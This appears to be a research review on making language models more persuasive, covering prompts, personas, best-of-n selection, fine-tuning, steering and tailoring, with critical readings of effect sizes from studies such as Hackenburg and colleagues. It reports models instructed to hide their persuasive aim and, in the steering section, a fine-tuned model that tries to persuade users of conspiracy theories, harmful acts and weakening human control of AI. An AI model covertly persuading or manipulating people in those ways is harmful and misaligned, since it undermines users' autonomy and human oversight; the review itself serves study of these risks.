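# Optimising language models to persuade: what has been tested and how much stronger it could become

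## What does it mean to optimise a model's output for persuasion, and how is the result measured?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Researchers have tested whether these models can change people's opinions and choices, at first mostly with single written messages and later also in live conversation. Optimising a model for persuasion means adjusting its instructions, its choice of replies or its training so that its output moves people further towards a chosen view. Some experiments did this with one line of text, while others used tens of thousands of recorded conversations. A figure for the persuasive power of AI therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the researchers tried to make the model persuasive, who the participants were, and what the comparison was.

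### Persuasion, manipulation and direct persuasion

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey later extended to October 2025, treats persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a direction chosen beforehand. When a language model does the persuading, the intention usually comes from a person's written instruction. Some writers count force and threats as persuasion, while others count only appeals to reason. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) takes a position in between, using persuasion as an umbrella term for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two.

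Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly treats it as the part of persuasion that subverts a person's reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead emphasises influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. These definitions give different results when a model hides its purpose but argues with facts, because the listener can check the facts but does not know why the model is presenting them. False claims are also hard to classify, since a false reason has the same form as rational persuasion. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats such cases as doubtful examples of rational persuasion.

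An opinion scale cannot show whether sound evidence convinced a listener or an invented statistic fooled them, because either could move the listener ten points. Most of the numbers in this field measure persuasion in the broad sense, which includes both.

Direct persuasion covers only cases where an AI system changes what a person believes or does through its own communication with that person. It excludes other ways of using AI to influence voters, such as a campaign team asking a model to draft its leaflets or a platform using AI to decide which posts people see.

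### From a one-line instruction to reinforcement learning

Most methods of optimisation can be ranked by strength. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared all but the strongest within one research programme, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, carried out the work with academic partners. The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2025 and in the journal *Science* in December 2025.

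The weakest method is simply to tell the model to be persuasive. In this study, the researchers told every persuading model to win the user over to a given political position, to strengthen the agreement of users who already held it, and not to reveal this aim. In the simplest condition, they added only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, so the model relied on what it had learned about persuasion in ordinary training.

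A longer prompt can add a persona (a character, identity or manner for the model to adopt) or a rhetorical strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote prompts for storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, facts and evidence, and several other approaches. In each of these prompts, they also told the model to play a canvasser who specialises in the technique. The plain instruction included no such role, so comparing it with the strategy prompts tests the strategy and a light persona together. The prompt can also be used for personalisation, which adapts the message to information about the recipient. To do this, the researchers paste in the person's starting opinion and stated reasons.

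In best-of-n selection, the model writes n candidate replies at each turn, a scorer rates them, and the person sees only the highest-rated one. The scorer is usually a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much a reply will persuade the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues used 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another.

A little statistics shows where the gain comes from. Suppose the true effects of the candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the scorer's ratings correlate with those effects at r. The expected gain from picking the top-rated candidate is then about

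r × s × m(n),

where m(n) is the average height, in standard deviations, of the largest of n random draws. It is 1.63 for 12 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With invented values of s = 2 points and r = 0.4, twelve candidates would add 1.3 points to a reply and a hundred would add 2.0. More candidates soon bring little. A better scorer helps in direct proportion, and so does a model whose replies differ more from one another. Selection can never send a reply that the model would not have written anyway.

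Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself. Researchers collect conversations in which people's views shifted a lot, then train the model further to imitate those conversations. The weakness of this method is that the model learns to copy everything in a successful conversation, including the parts that didn't help to persuade.

Reinforcement learning is one of the stronger methods. The model generates many replies, each reply gets a reward based on its result, and training makes the kinds of reply that got high rewards more likely. Over many rounds, the model can learn tactics that were not in any example. The reward can be based on how real people's opinions change, on a reward model's score, or on the response of a simulated listener, a language model that plays the person being persuaded. Noels and colleagues describe one use in debt collection, where the training aimed to get users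 to repay overdue debts. Hackenburg and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning. Their "reward modelling" is best-of-n selection with a reward model as the scorer, though readers who know the term from other AI research may take it for something stronger.

Post-training is training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of text. It includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Hackenburg and colleagues also count selection as post-training, although it does not change the model that replies. The methods are ordered by how strongly each can in principle optimise for persuasion, but a stronger method may not work better in practice. In this study, selection clearly helped the openly available models, but fine-tuning did not.

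### The standard experiment

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited English-speaking adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A short writing test screened out people who gave incoherent answers. The researchers gave each participant one of 707 political positions, for example that the UK should reach Net Zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants rated from 0 to 100 their support for the policy, their agreement that it was a bad idea (scored in reverse), and their agreement that it would have good consequences. The average of the three ratings was the participant's starting attitude.

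The study then randomly assigned most participants to discuss the issue with one of 19 models. These ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable models available in May 2025. Conversations had to last at least two turns and could last up to ten. Participants earned nothing extra for continuing past the second turn, yet the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group mostly chatted with a model about something unpolitical, such as dogs, cats or iPhones. Afterwards, everyone marked the same three scales again.

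The control group accounts for changes in people's answers that the persuasion didn't cause. People who mark a scale twice rarely choose the same point, and a pleasant chat with a machine might make them more agreeable about everything. Random assignment spreads these influences evenly across the groups, so a systematic difference at the end should come from the persuasion. The researchers also randomly assigned the model, the strategy and the use of personal information, which let them estimate each one's effect.

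Accounts of the research by Hackenburg and colleagues give its size as either 76,977 participants or about 42,000. The abstract in *Science* uses the larger figure, which is the sum of the participants with usable final answers in the three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812). Many people took part in more than one study and were counted each time. The Prolific accounts show 42,357 different individuals. The participants were not a representative sample of the British public, though weighting the main analyses by age, sex and education to match the census made almost no difference.

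### What a percentage point measures

The persuasive effect is the average final attitude of the people exposed to persuasion minus that of the control group, in percentage points on the 0 to 100 scale. In this invented example, two groups of four people have the same starting scores, and the last two columns show two ways the conversation might have gone.

| Score before | Control group, after | Persuaded group, after: all move a little | Persuaded group, after: one moves a lot |
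|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 | 30 | 20 |
| 35 | 36 | 45 | 75 |
| 65 | 65 | 75 | 65 |
| 80 | 81 | 90 | 80 |
| Average: 50 | 51 | 60 | 60 |

The effect is 60 − 51 = 9 percentage points in both cases. (Subtracting the starting average of 50 instead would credit the model with a point that the control group also gained.) In the third column, everyone's support for the policy rose by ten points, but nobody crossed the middle of the scale. In the fourth, three people did not move and one went from opposition to firm support. The share who changed sides is 0% in the third column and 25% in the fourth, so a 9-point effect does not mean that 9% of people changed their minds.

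With thousands of participants, the calculation is the same in principle, but a statistical adjustment for each person's starting attitude makes the estimate more precise. Across all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the average effect was 9.4 points, and among people who initially disagreed with the position it was 15.2. Some of that difference may arise because people who already agree can't move as far up the scale, since someone who starts at 95 can gain only five points.

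Percentage points are also easy to confuse with percentages. A method that raises an effect from 8 percentage points to 10 adds 2 percentage points, but it is also 25% more persuasive, and headline writers tend to use the 25% figure.

### Conversation against a written message

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) sorts persuasion experiments by whether they use a single static message, a conversation between models in which some stand in for people, or a conversation between a model and a person. Much of the older evidence comes from static messages, because it is cheaper to collect, so it matters how much conversation adds to the persuasive effect.

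Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversation with a single message by giving some participants a 200-word message from the model and no chance to reply. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points against the control group, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.60. The paper reports these advantages of conversation as 41% and 52%. The 52% matches the point estimates, but 2.94 divided by 6.1 is 48%, not 41%, so it is safer to give GPT-4o's advantage as roughly three points.

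Part of the advantage may come from quantity. A nine-minute conversation can hold far more argument than a 200-word message, including more fact-checkable claims. The researchers call the number of these claims per conversation information density. The comparison therefore shows that a conversation is more persuasive than a short message, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being able to answer back.

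The conversation's advantage over the static message also shrank with time. In the first study, the researchers questioned participants again a month later. Among those who answered both times, the effect of the GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.80 points to 3.17, and that of the static message from 6.05 to 3.00. This reduced the conversation's lead from 2.75 points to 0.17, although the margins of error are wide enough that a lasting difference of about a point is possible.

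Other studies found no advantage for conversation over static messages, even at the start. Noels and colleagues cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a six-turn chat changed policy attitudes no more than one generic message did. They also cite the Hebrew experiments in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), where static paragraphs persuaded as well as real-time conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight one-shot comparisons and four interactive ones. However, it measured how models performed relative to human persuaders in each format, and four comparisons is very few.

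Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, the three-point difference had a standard error of 0.76 points. An experiment of the same design with a tenth of the participants would have a standard error of about 2.4 points and would fail to detect a true three-point difference more than half the time. The immediate advantage of conversation is therefore fairly secure for this kind of issue and participant, but it is much less certain that the advantage lasts.

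### Three distances

The 9-point effect was measured in a paid survey, using particular models with particular instructions. People who ask how much stronger AI persuasion could become often treat three different comparisons with that figure as one.

One gap is between what researchers have tried and the best results anyone could get from the same model. Methods for getting those results are called elicitation, and the study by Hackenburg and colleagues seems not to have exhausted them. Its scorer chose only among replies to the same prompt, which is why they call the gain from selection a probable lower bound. They also found a difference of 3.50 points in persuasion between two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of equal size, that OpenAI had post-trained differently.

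A separate measure is the difference in persuasiveness between today's models and more capable ones. Experimenters must put equal effort into getting the best performance from both, or a well-prompted old model may look better than a carelessly used new one. Stronger human opponents are useful as a fixed benchmark for this comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested AI against competitive debaters, including four world champions.

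The experiment also differed from ordinary life. Participants had agreed to spend time on the task, and they recorded their opinions on a scale straight afterwards. They did not have to vote, spend money or defend their new opinion to a friend. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, the institute's own account of the study, leaves open whether people would have such conversations unprompted.

Better elicitation and better models would both make persuasion stronger than the effects measured so far, while the move from experiments to ordinary life may well make it weaker. These three factors are not independent, because the long, fact-heavy conversations that worked best in the experiments are, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, perhaps the hardest to get people to sit through without being paid.

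## Does giving the model a persona make it more persuasive?

Giving a model a persona is one of the easiest ways to try to make it more persuasive, because it takes only a few sentences in the prompt. The idea comes from social psychology. People tend to like others who resemble them (the similarity-attraction effect), and they are often easier to persuade when the speaker seems to be on their side or argues from their values. A model that can write like a Republican, an introvert or a warm friend might gain some of the same advantage. In experiments with human listeners, personas have mostly not made models better at changing beliefs, though some changed how people felt about the model.

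### GPT-4 as a party supporter

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. It predates the UK study of 707 political positions, which Kobi Hackenburg also led. In late 2023 the team recruited 4,955 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The control group read nothing. Everyone else read three messages, one each on vaccine mandates, whether US elections are rigged, and deporting illegal immigrants. The three messages each person read had the same kind of author, and either all argued for the stated positions or all argued against them.

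To create the persona, the researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan American Democrat or Republican and to pick arguments that such a person would find persuasive. They forbade open party cues, including any mention of liberals or conservatives. The comparison prompt gave the model no role. In both prompts, the researchers asked for about 187 words and told the model to try to pass as human. They generated three messages for each combination of persona, issue and side.

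When GPT-4 argued for a position, having it role-play as a supporter of the reader's own party moved opinion 1.23 points further than the plain prompt did. When it argued against a position, role-play did 1.28 points worse than the plain prompt. The paper prints both figures as positive numbers because they measure support for the position, which a message against it is meant to lower. Neither difference is statistically significant (P = 0.258 and 0.244), and they roughly cancel out on average.

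Matching the persona to the reader's party also made no significant difference overall compared with using the opposite party's persona. The matched persona did beat the mismatched one on two of the six claims, by 4.26 points for messages claiming that US elections are rigged and by 3.69 points for messages against vaccine mandates. On vaccine mandates, however, the matched persona did no better than the plain prompt, which suggests that the gap arose because the mismatched persona made the messages less persuasive. On rigged elections, the matched persona beat the plain prompt by 2.55 points, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

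Hackenburg and colleagues also paid eight political consultants to write 18 messages for comparison. Plain GPT-4's messages were more persuasive than the consultants' by 3.01 points when arguing for a position and by 2.35 when arguing against. With role-play, GPT-4's advantage was 4.24 points when arguing for a position and a non-significant 1.08 when arguing against. All eight consultants were Democrats and the model's advantage appeared only on right-leaning messages, so the consultants may have been worse at arguing for views they did not hold.

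Role-play did poorly partly because readers often failed to recognise the persona. They identified the party that GPT-4 was playing only 46% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent partisans' beliefs accurately, or that training on human feedback has reduced the range of views within each party to a stereotype. Their ban on party cues probably also weakened the effect, since earlier research had found such cues persuasive. The experiment therefore tested a persona expressed only through style and choice of argument, which is a weaker treatment than having the writer openly claim to be a fellow Republican.

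Simulated listeners seem to respond to similarity more readily than people do. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), one model tried to persuade another while both played personas, and nearly every persuader was more effective once the two personas shared half their attributes. The paper treats this as a check that the simulation reproduces human social behaviour. But a model playing a listener may have learned from text that people trust those like themselves, and may act on this more consistently than a person would. Anyone who used such listeners to choose a persona could end up with one that persuades models but not people.

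### Dialogue about the listener's situation, and a chatbot called Benji

In "persona-based dialogue", the persona is sometimes the listener's rather than the model's, as in Chockkalingam (2025), *Comparing the persuasiveness of humans and large language models in persona-based dialogue*, a University of British Columbia thesis, and the related workshop paper *Should I go vegan* (Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues, 2025). The listener had an everyday dilemma, such as whether to adopt a vegan diet. The persuader, either another person or a system based on GPT-4, knew nothing about the listener at the start and had to work out which arguments would suit them. GPT-4 seemed more persuasive and more empathetic, while the human persuaders were better at finding out new information about the listener. The comparison is between a model and people, so it does not show what a persona adds to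 a model, and it measures perceived rather than actual persuasiveness.

*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (Novozhilova, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a persona affects behaviour, in this case giving to charity. Students visited a mock website for an animal rescue charity. Half of them met a chatbot that had a robot avatar, introduced itself as Benji, and said it loved animals and had worked for the charity for two years. The other half met a chatbot with no avatar, name or history. In both cases a researcher in another room typed the replies from a fixed script, so no language model took part. The script used either statistics about homeless animals or a moving story about a rescued cat. The researchers had told the students that they would enter a raffle for $10, and the chatbot asked how much of this money they would donate.

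Benji's name and backstory did not raise donations (P = 0.70). This is weak evidence, because the final sample had only 76 people and 81.6% of them offered the full $10. The average was already $8.66, so even a better persona had little room to raise it. The researchers also conclude that the persona made people think less of the chatbot, at least when it argued from statistics. Their numbers are hard to follow, because they read one negative coefficient as evidence that Benji seemed more human and another as evidence that people liked him less. The findings on impressions therefore deserve little weight.

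### Matching personality and opinion

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, used a much newer model, GPT-5, and a larger sample of 1,000 people in the UK. Participants chatted with the model for three to five minutes about one of five topics, including space exploration, higher taxes for the rich and quotas for women in leadership. A prompt made the model either extroverted or introverted and gave it an opinion for or against the proposal. The extroversion instructions drew on keywords from a standard personality questionnaire and on research into how extroverts and introverts write.

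This persona was recognisable, at least to other software. On the questionnaire, the extrovert version of the model scored 5.00 out of 5 for extroversion and the introvert version scored 1.27. A second copy of GPT-5, acting as judge, identified the personality correctly in 47 of 50 simulated conversations.

Yet the two personalities were equally persuasive. On a five-point scale, opinions moved towards the model's side by an average of 0.198 points with the extroverted model and 0.200 with the introverted one, or roughly 5 points on a 100-point scale. Whether the model's personality matched the participant's made no significant difference either. Participants rated the extroverted model as warmer, by 0.39 points out of 5, and took slightly more turns with it. Introverted participants trusted the introverted model less than extroverted participants did, the opposite of what similarity-attraction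 predicts.

Shared opinions had a larger effect on people's impressions. Participants rated a model that agreed with them as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. However, their opinions moved further after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Eder and colleagues suggest that models may be unusually effective when they disagree with the user. They point out that only 3% of participants had reached the end of the scale, so a lack of room to move is unlikely to be the main reason that agreeing models changed opinions less.

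The result for disagreement could also arise without any persuasion, because people who give an unusually strong opinion once tend to give a milder one the next time. In this experiment, such drift would count as movement towards a disagreeing model and away from an agreeing one. No group skipped the persuasion, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would not favour the extrovert over the introvert, though, so the null result for personality is more reliable than the result for disagreement.

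### Warmth, trust and belief

Ratings of a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to its effect on belief, and so are ratings of a text's style. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) found that giving LLaMA3 different personas substantially changed how persuasive its wording was, even when its only task was to paraphrase a text. The scores came from a model trained on 2,697 pairs of short texts, for which human annotators had judged which text used more persuasive language and by how much. They measure how persuasive a text sounds, not whether it changes readers' opinions.

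*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured warmth, trust, belief and a decision in one experiment. In it, 407 people in the UK read about Harborview, a fictional city threatened by floods. Experts had recommended setting aside a budget for the risks of a new flood barrier, at the expense of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against the experts, and answered both questions again.

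The assistant used the same prewritten arguments for everyone, and only the presentation changed. The warm version opened by praising the question and added emojis. In a second change, which the researchers call contextualisation, the assistant explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Each of the four combinations had 100 to 103 participants.

The neutral assistant was the most persuasive. The loss of confidence in the experts was 7.16 points smaller when the assistant was only warm, and 7.06 points smaller when it only contextualised its answers. An assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the neutral one. The researchers suggest that praise and personal references may have made the intent to persuade more obvious. They also suggest that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, since contextualised answers were about 21 words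 longer and the extra words contained nothing about the budget.

The seven-point penalties are less certain than the null results elsewhere. Their margins of error extend from a penalty of under 1 point to one of nearly 14, and they were no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for the length and readability of the answers. The sample was also too small to detect effects of this size reliably, and significant results from such samples tend to overstate the effect. It is safer to conclude that warmth and contextualisation did not help than that they do harm.

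Participants noticed the warmth but did not trust the warm assistant more. Yazan and colleagues also found no sign that either feature worked through trust. People who considered the assistant competent did move further from the experts, while those who felt emotional trust in it moved less. The trust questions came after the decision, so it is unclear whether trust influenced the decision or the decision influenced trust.

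The assistant's presentation barely affected people's decisions. Of the people who first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the conversation, with no detectable difference between the four assistants. Only 9.5% of those who first rejected it changed their minds the other way, so the assistant probably influenced people. But the city was invented and the choice had no consequences for participants.

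### Steering a model towards a trait

A prompt describes a persona in words and leaves the model to interpret it. Activation steering changes the model's internal state directly. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Researchers record these numbers while the model gives replies that show a trait, such as flattery, and again while it gives replies that don't. Subtracting one average from the other leaves a direction, v, associated with the trait. When the model later writes a reply, they add a multiple of v to its state h at a chosen layer:

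h′ = h + c × v.

A larger c should strengthen the trait, a negative c should weaken it, and setting c to zero restores the original model. This lets researchers adjust the persona in small steps, which is hard to do with a written description. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used the method to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. In a calibration study, 297 people ranked replies produced at different strengths, to test whether they noticed the change and whether the text stayed coherent.

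Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, used steering to test whether a model with a persona begins to persuade people unasked. They worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and prepared directions for evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (making things up). They built a fourth direction, for persuasion, from 36 pairs of replies in which one reply tried to persuade and the other did not. They steered a single layer in some runs and every layer in others. When steering every layer, they added at each layer only the difference between its direction and the previous layer's. Each addition carries forward, so the total at any layer is roughly that layer's own direction rather than the sum of all the directions so far.

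The test used 600 claims, ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, the model replied without any instruction to persuade, and another model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user of the claim. Steering made little consistent difference, even with the direction built from persuasion attempts. The hallucinating persona raised the share of replies that tried to persuade from 24% to 28% for conspiracy theories, but the share stayed level or fell in most other categories.

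Fine-tuning did have an effect. Chang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on replies written in an evil persona, and another on about a thousand persuasive arguments about harmless topics, after removing the deceptive ones. The table gives the percentage of replies in which each model tried to persuade the user of three kinds of harmful claim.

| Type of claim | Original model | After training on the evil persona | After training on harmless persuasion |
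|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The evil model's attempts to defend harmless facts against a doubtful user also fell from 91% to 6%. The effect of training on ordinary persuasion thus spread to topics not in the training examples, though only slightly to the worst of them.

These percentages measure how often the model tried to persuade. No human read the replies, so a model that argues for kidnapping in 82% of conversations may convince nobody. The judge also seems to have had a low threshold for what counts as an attempt, since it found attempts in 78% of the original model's replies on controversial topics, although the researchers describe that model as typically balanced. They tested only one small model, with one dataset for each kind of training. The results are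 evidence that training can make a model try to persuade more often, but they don't show whether it becomes better at persuading.

### How much optimisation these studies contain

The experiments with human participants put very little effort into finding an effective persona.

| Study | Versions of the persona | Contact with each person | Revision after trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (role-play) | One prompt for each party | Three messages of about 187 words | None reported |
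| Novozhilova and colleagues | One name and backstory | One short scripted chat | None reported |
| Eder and colleagues | One prompt for each personality | Three to five minutes | User tests and a pilot with 100 people |
| Yazan and colleagues | One warm style | One chat, in a study lasting about 12 minutes | None reported |

None of the researchers optimised a persona for persuasion by measuring how much it changed listeners' views, rewriting it and testing it again. Eder and colleagues refined their prompt before the main experiment, but the checks they report were of whether the personality was recognisable. Hackenburg and colleagues say of their role-play experiment that a motivated group could probably get stronger effects by repeatedly generating and testing messages.

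The null results still suggest that writing one persona prompt and using whatever the model produces won't add much persuasion. Working back from the P values in the role-play experiment gives a combined estimate for the two sides of the argument that is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. A five-point gain from that prompt would almost certainly have shown up. Part of the reason may be that the comparison model is already pleasant to talk to. Participants in the flood experiment rated even the neutral assistants above the midpoint for warmth, so a warm persona had less to add.

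Testing one persona doesn't show how good the best persona would be. That depends on how much personas differ in their effects, and the formula for best-of-n selection gives a rough estimate of the possible gain. Suppose a campaign wrote twenty personas and tested each on about 550 people, the average group size in the role-play experiment. That would take 11,000 participants and leave an error of roughly 0.8 points on each persona's score. If the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top-scoring persona would be expected to beat the average one by about 2.5 points. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected gain would be only half a point, which would hardly justify the cost. Both standard deviations are invented, because each study tried only one or two personas of a given kind, too few to estimate the real one.

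If people are persuaded mainly by arguments, personas that leave the arguments unchanged should all be about equally persuasive, and the identical results for GPT-5's two personalities fit this view. But these experiments didn't test several features that might make one persona more persuasive than another, such as an open claim to share the listener's party, an invented life story like those researchers used on Reddit, or a relationship that lasts for months. Nor did any of the persona experiments with human listeners use a model that researchers had trained for the role. This may matter, because fine-tuning greatly changed how often Qwen tried to persuade, while steering hardly changed it.

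## Which instructed strategies help, and does tailoring the argument to the listener add anything?

If people respond mainly to arguments, a rhetorical strategy should matter more than a persona, because a strategy changes what the speaker says while a persona mainly changes who seems to be speaking. For their UK study of 707 political positions, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight prompts and randomly assigned one to each conversation. The table gives each prompt's instruction and an invented example of how it might apply to the claim that the UK should reach Net Zero by 2050.

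| Prompt | Instruction to the model | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and plenty of evidence | Figures on the price of wind power and the cost of floods |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | A family whose house flooded twice in three years |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's own core values | For a patriotic listener, independence from foreign gas |
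| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views fully before arguing | Questions about the listener's heating bills and worries |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones | A poll of people in the listener's region |
| Debate | Combine techniques found in transcripts of UK parliamentary debates | A rebuttal of the cost objection, then an appeal to national leadership |
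| Mega | Use any or none of the six strategies above | Whatever the model chooses |
| Plain instruction | Be as persuasive as possible | Whatever the model produces by default |

### Facts did better than psychological techniques

The information prompt worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 points relative to the control group, compared with 8.34 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. In a direct comparison, it beat the plain instruction by 2.29 points (margin of error 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt beat the plain instruction by 1.37 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain instruction.

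The "mega" prompt gained at most 1.37 points, the runner-up's figure, so it gained at least 0.9 points less than the information prompt. Models that were free to choose among the strategies evidently did not settle on the most effective one.

Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, where the canvasser spends much of the visit listening. It may have been at a disadvantage in this experiment because the conversations were short, so every turn spent on questions left less room for argument. Participants had also typed out the reasons for their opinion before the chat, which may already have prompted some of the reflection that deep canvassing aims for. Moral reframing is difficult because the model usually has to infer a stranger's core values from a few short messages.

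Motivational interviewing, another listening technique, did poorly in Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. It is a counselling method in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change. The researchers ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. They expected a six-turn motivational interview with GPT-4 to be the most persuasive of four approaches. It was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. A likely reason is that the model supplied no arguments of its own in these interviews.

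Noels and colleagues describe other experiments that support using evidence. Teigen and colleagues found that arguments were more persuasive when the prompt asked for statistics instead of stories. Sun and colleagues found that human persuaders did better with stories, while people rated AI persuaders as more useful when they gave information. This difference might be because a model has no experiences of its own to recount, although people can rate a persuader as useful without changing their opinion. Elaraby and colleagues found that it also helped to tell models to argue against the alternative as well as for their own side.

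Hackenburg and colleagues wrote only one prompt for each strategy, so their ranking is strictly of eight prompts. Their samples were large enough to rule out chance as the reason for the information prompt's lead. But as with personas, a moral reframing prompt refined through testing might beat the plain instruction. The information prompt's lead was also larger for GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for the August 2024 version, so a ranking from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

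### Choosing strategies with simulated people

Testing many strategies on people is expensive, but researchers can screen them on simulated listeners first. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes did this for messages about climate change and single-use plastic in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (2025). They tested seven strategies in 15,000 simulated interactions and kept four: asking people to picture their future selves, appealing to moral duty and social norms, recommending concrete actions, and "freestyle", in which the model chose its own approach. They dropped scientific information, among others.

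The researchers then tried the four strategies on 1,200 American adults, of whom 1,129 gave usable answers. Each person read a fixed text or talked to either a standard or a personalised chatbot. The researchers also used language models as participants, some playing copies of the real people, built from their profiles and survey answers, and others playing invented characters.

After the standard chat, support for climate policies rose by about 1.4 points out of 100 among real people, 5.0 among their simulated copies and 10.1 among the invented characters. In the analysis of real people alone, almost nothing was statistically significant. The personalised chat about the future self slightly raised people's intentions to act (P = 0.04), and the standard chat slightly raised their scores for sustainable consumption (P = 0.034). With nine outcomes and several comparisons for each, chance could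 easily produce two results like these.

The simulation exaggerated every effect and apparently also put the strategies in the wrong order, so it may not have been useful even for choosing among them. Across the four strategies, changes in self-reported behaviour among simulated participants correlated at −0.97 with changes among real people. Four strategies are too few for a reliable correlation, and real people responded so similarly to all four that their order means little. Even so, the screening did not predict that people would barely respond. It also ruled out the strategy closest to the prompt that did best in the UK study, so no chatbot used that strategy with real participants.

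### Three ways of personalising a conversation

If a persuader knows why someone holds an opinion, it can address that reason first. Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in three ways. In the first study, they added the participant's starting score and written explanation to the prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with this information plus nine details, including age, education, party and trust in AI. In the second and third studies, they gave the same details to the reward model so that it could pick the reply most likely to persuade that person.

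Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (margin of error 0.22 to 0.64), roughly a twentieth of the study's average persuasive effect. None of the methods added more than one point in any study.

Participants answered the model several times, so even the untailored model could respond to their objections. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having information about a person before the conversation starts, beyond what the model can learn during it.

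A model writing a single message can't learn about the reader as it goes, so advance information should help more than it does in a conversation. Argyle and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write either a generic message or one based on demographic and political answers the participant gave at the start of the survey. All the messages argued against the participant's initial opinion. Both kinds had similar effects, about 2.5 to 4 points for most of the approaches tested. The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a gain of half a point.

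Argyle and colleagues also checked what the tailoring had changed. When they mapped the full messages by meaning, the tailored and generic ones formed separate clusters. But when they had GPT-4o summarise each message's main argument in one sentence, the summaries of the two kinds largely overlapped. The researchers wanted this overlap because it let them vary the presentation while holding the argument constant. It also suggests that information about the reader rarely led GPT-4 to a different argument.

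Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, likewise found no advantage for GPT-4 messages tailored to personal attributes, regardless of which attributes were used or how many. The untargeted messages were already persuasive, and they suggest that the best case for a policy may rest on features that appeal to almost everyone. GPT-4 may also have inaccurately represented the beliefs of particular demographic groups, which would fit its poor imitations of partisans in the role-play experiment.

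In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts reject the conclusion that personalisation cannot work. They tested one model with one prompting approach and think the result may be a lower bound on what tailoring can do. However, Noels and colleagues report that when Lin and colleagues removed personalisation from a chatbot in a live-conversation experiment on the Polish presidential election, universal arguments worked just as well.

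### What the 81% figure means

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure. In the study, 900 people held short debates against either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). An earlier preprint, which the Swiss university EPFL publicised in *AI's new power of persuasion*, gave 81.7%.

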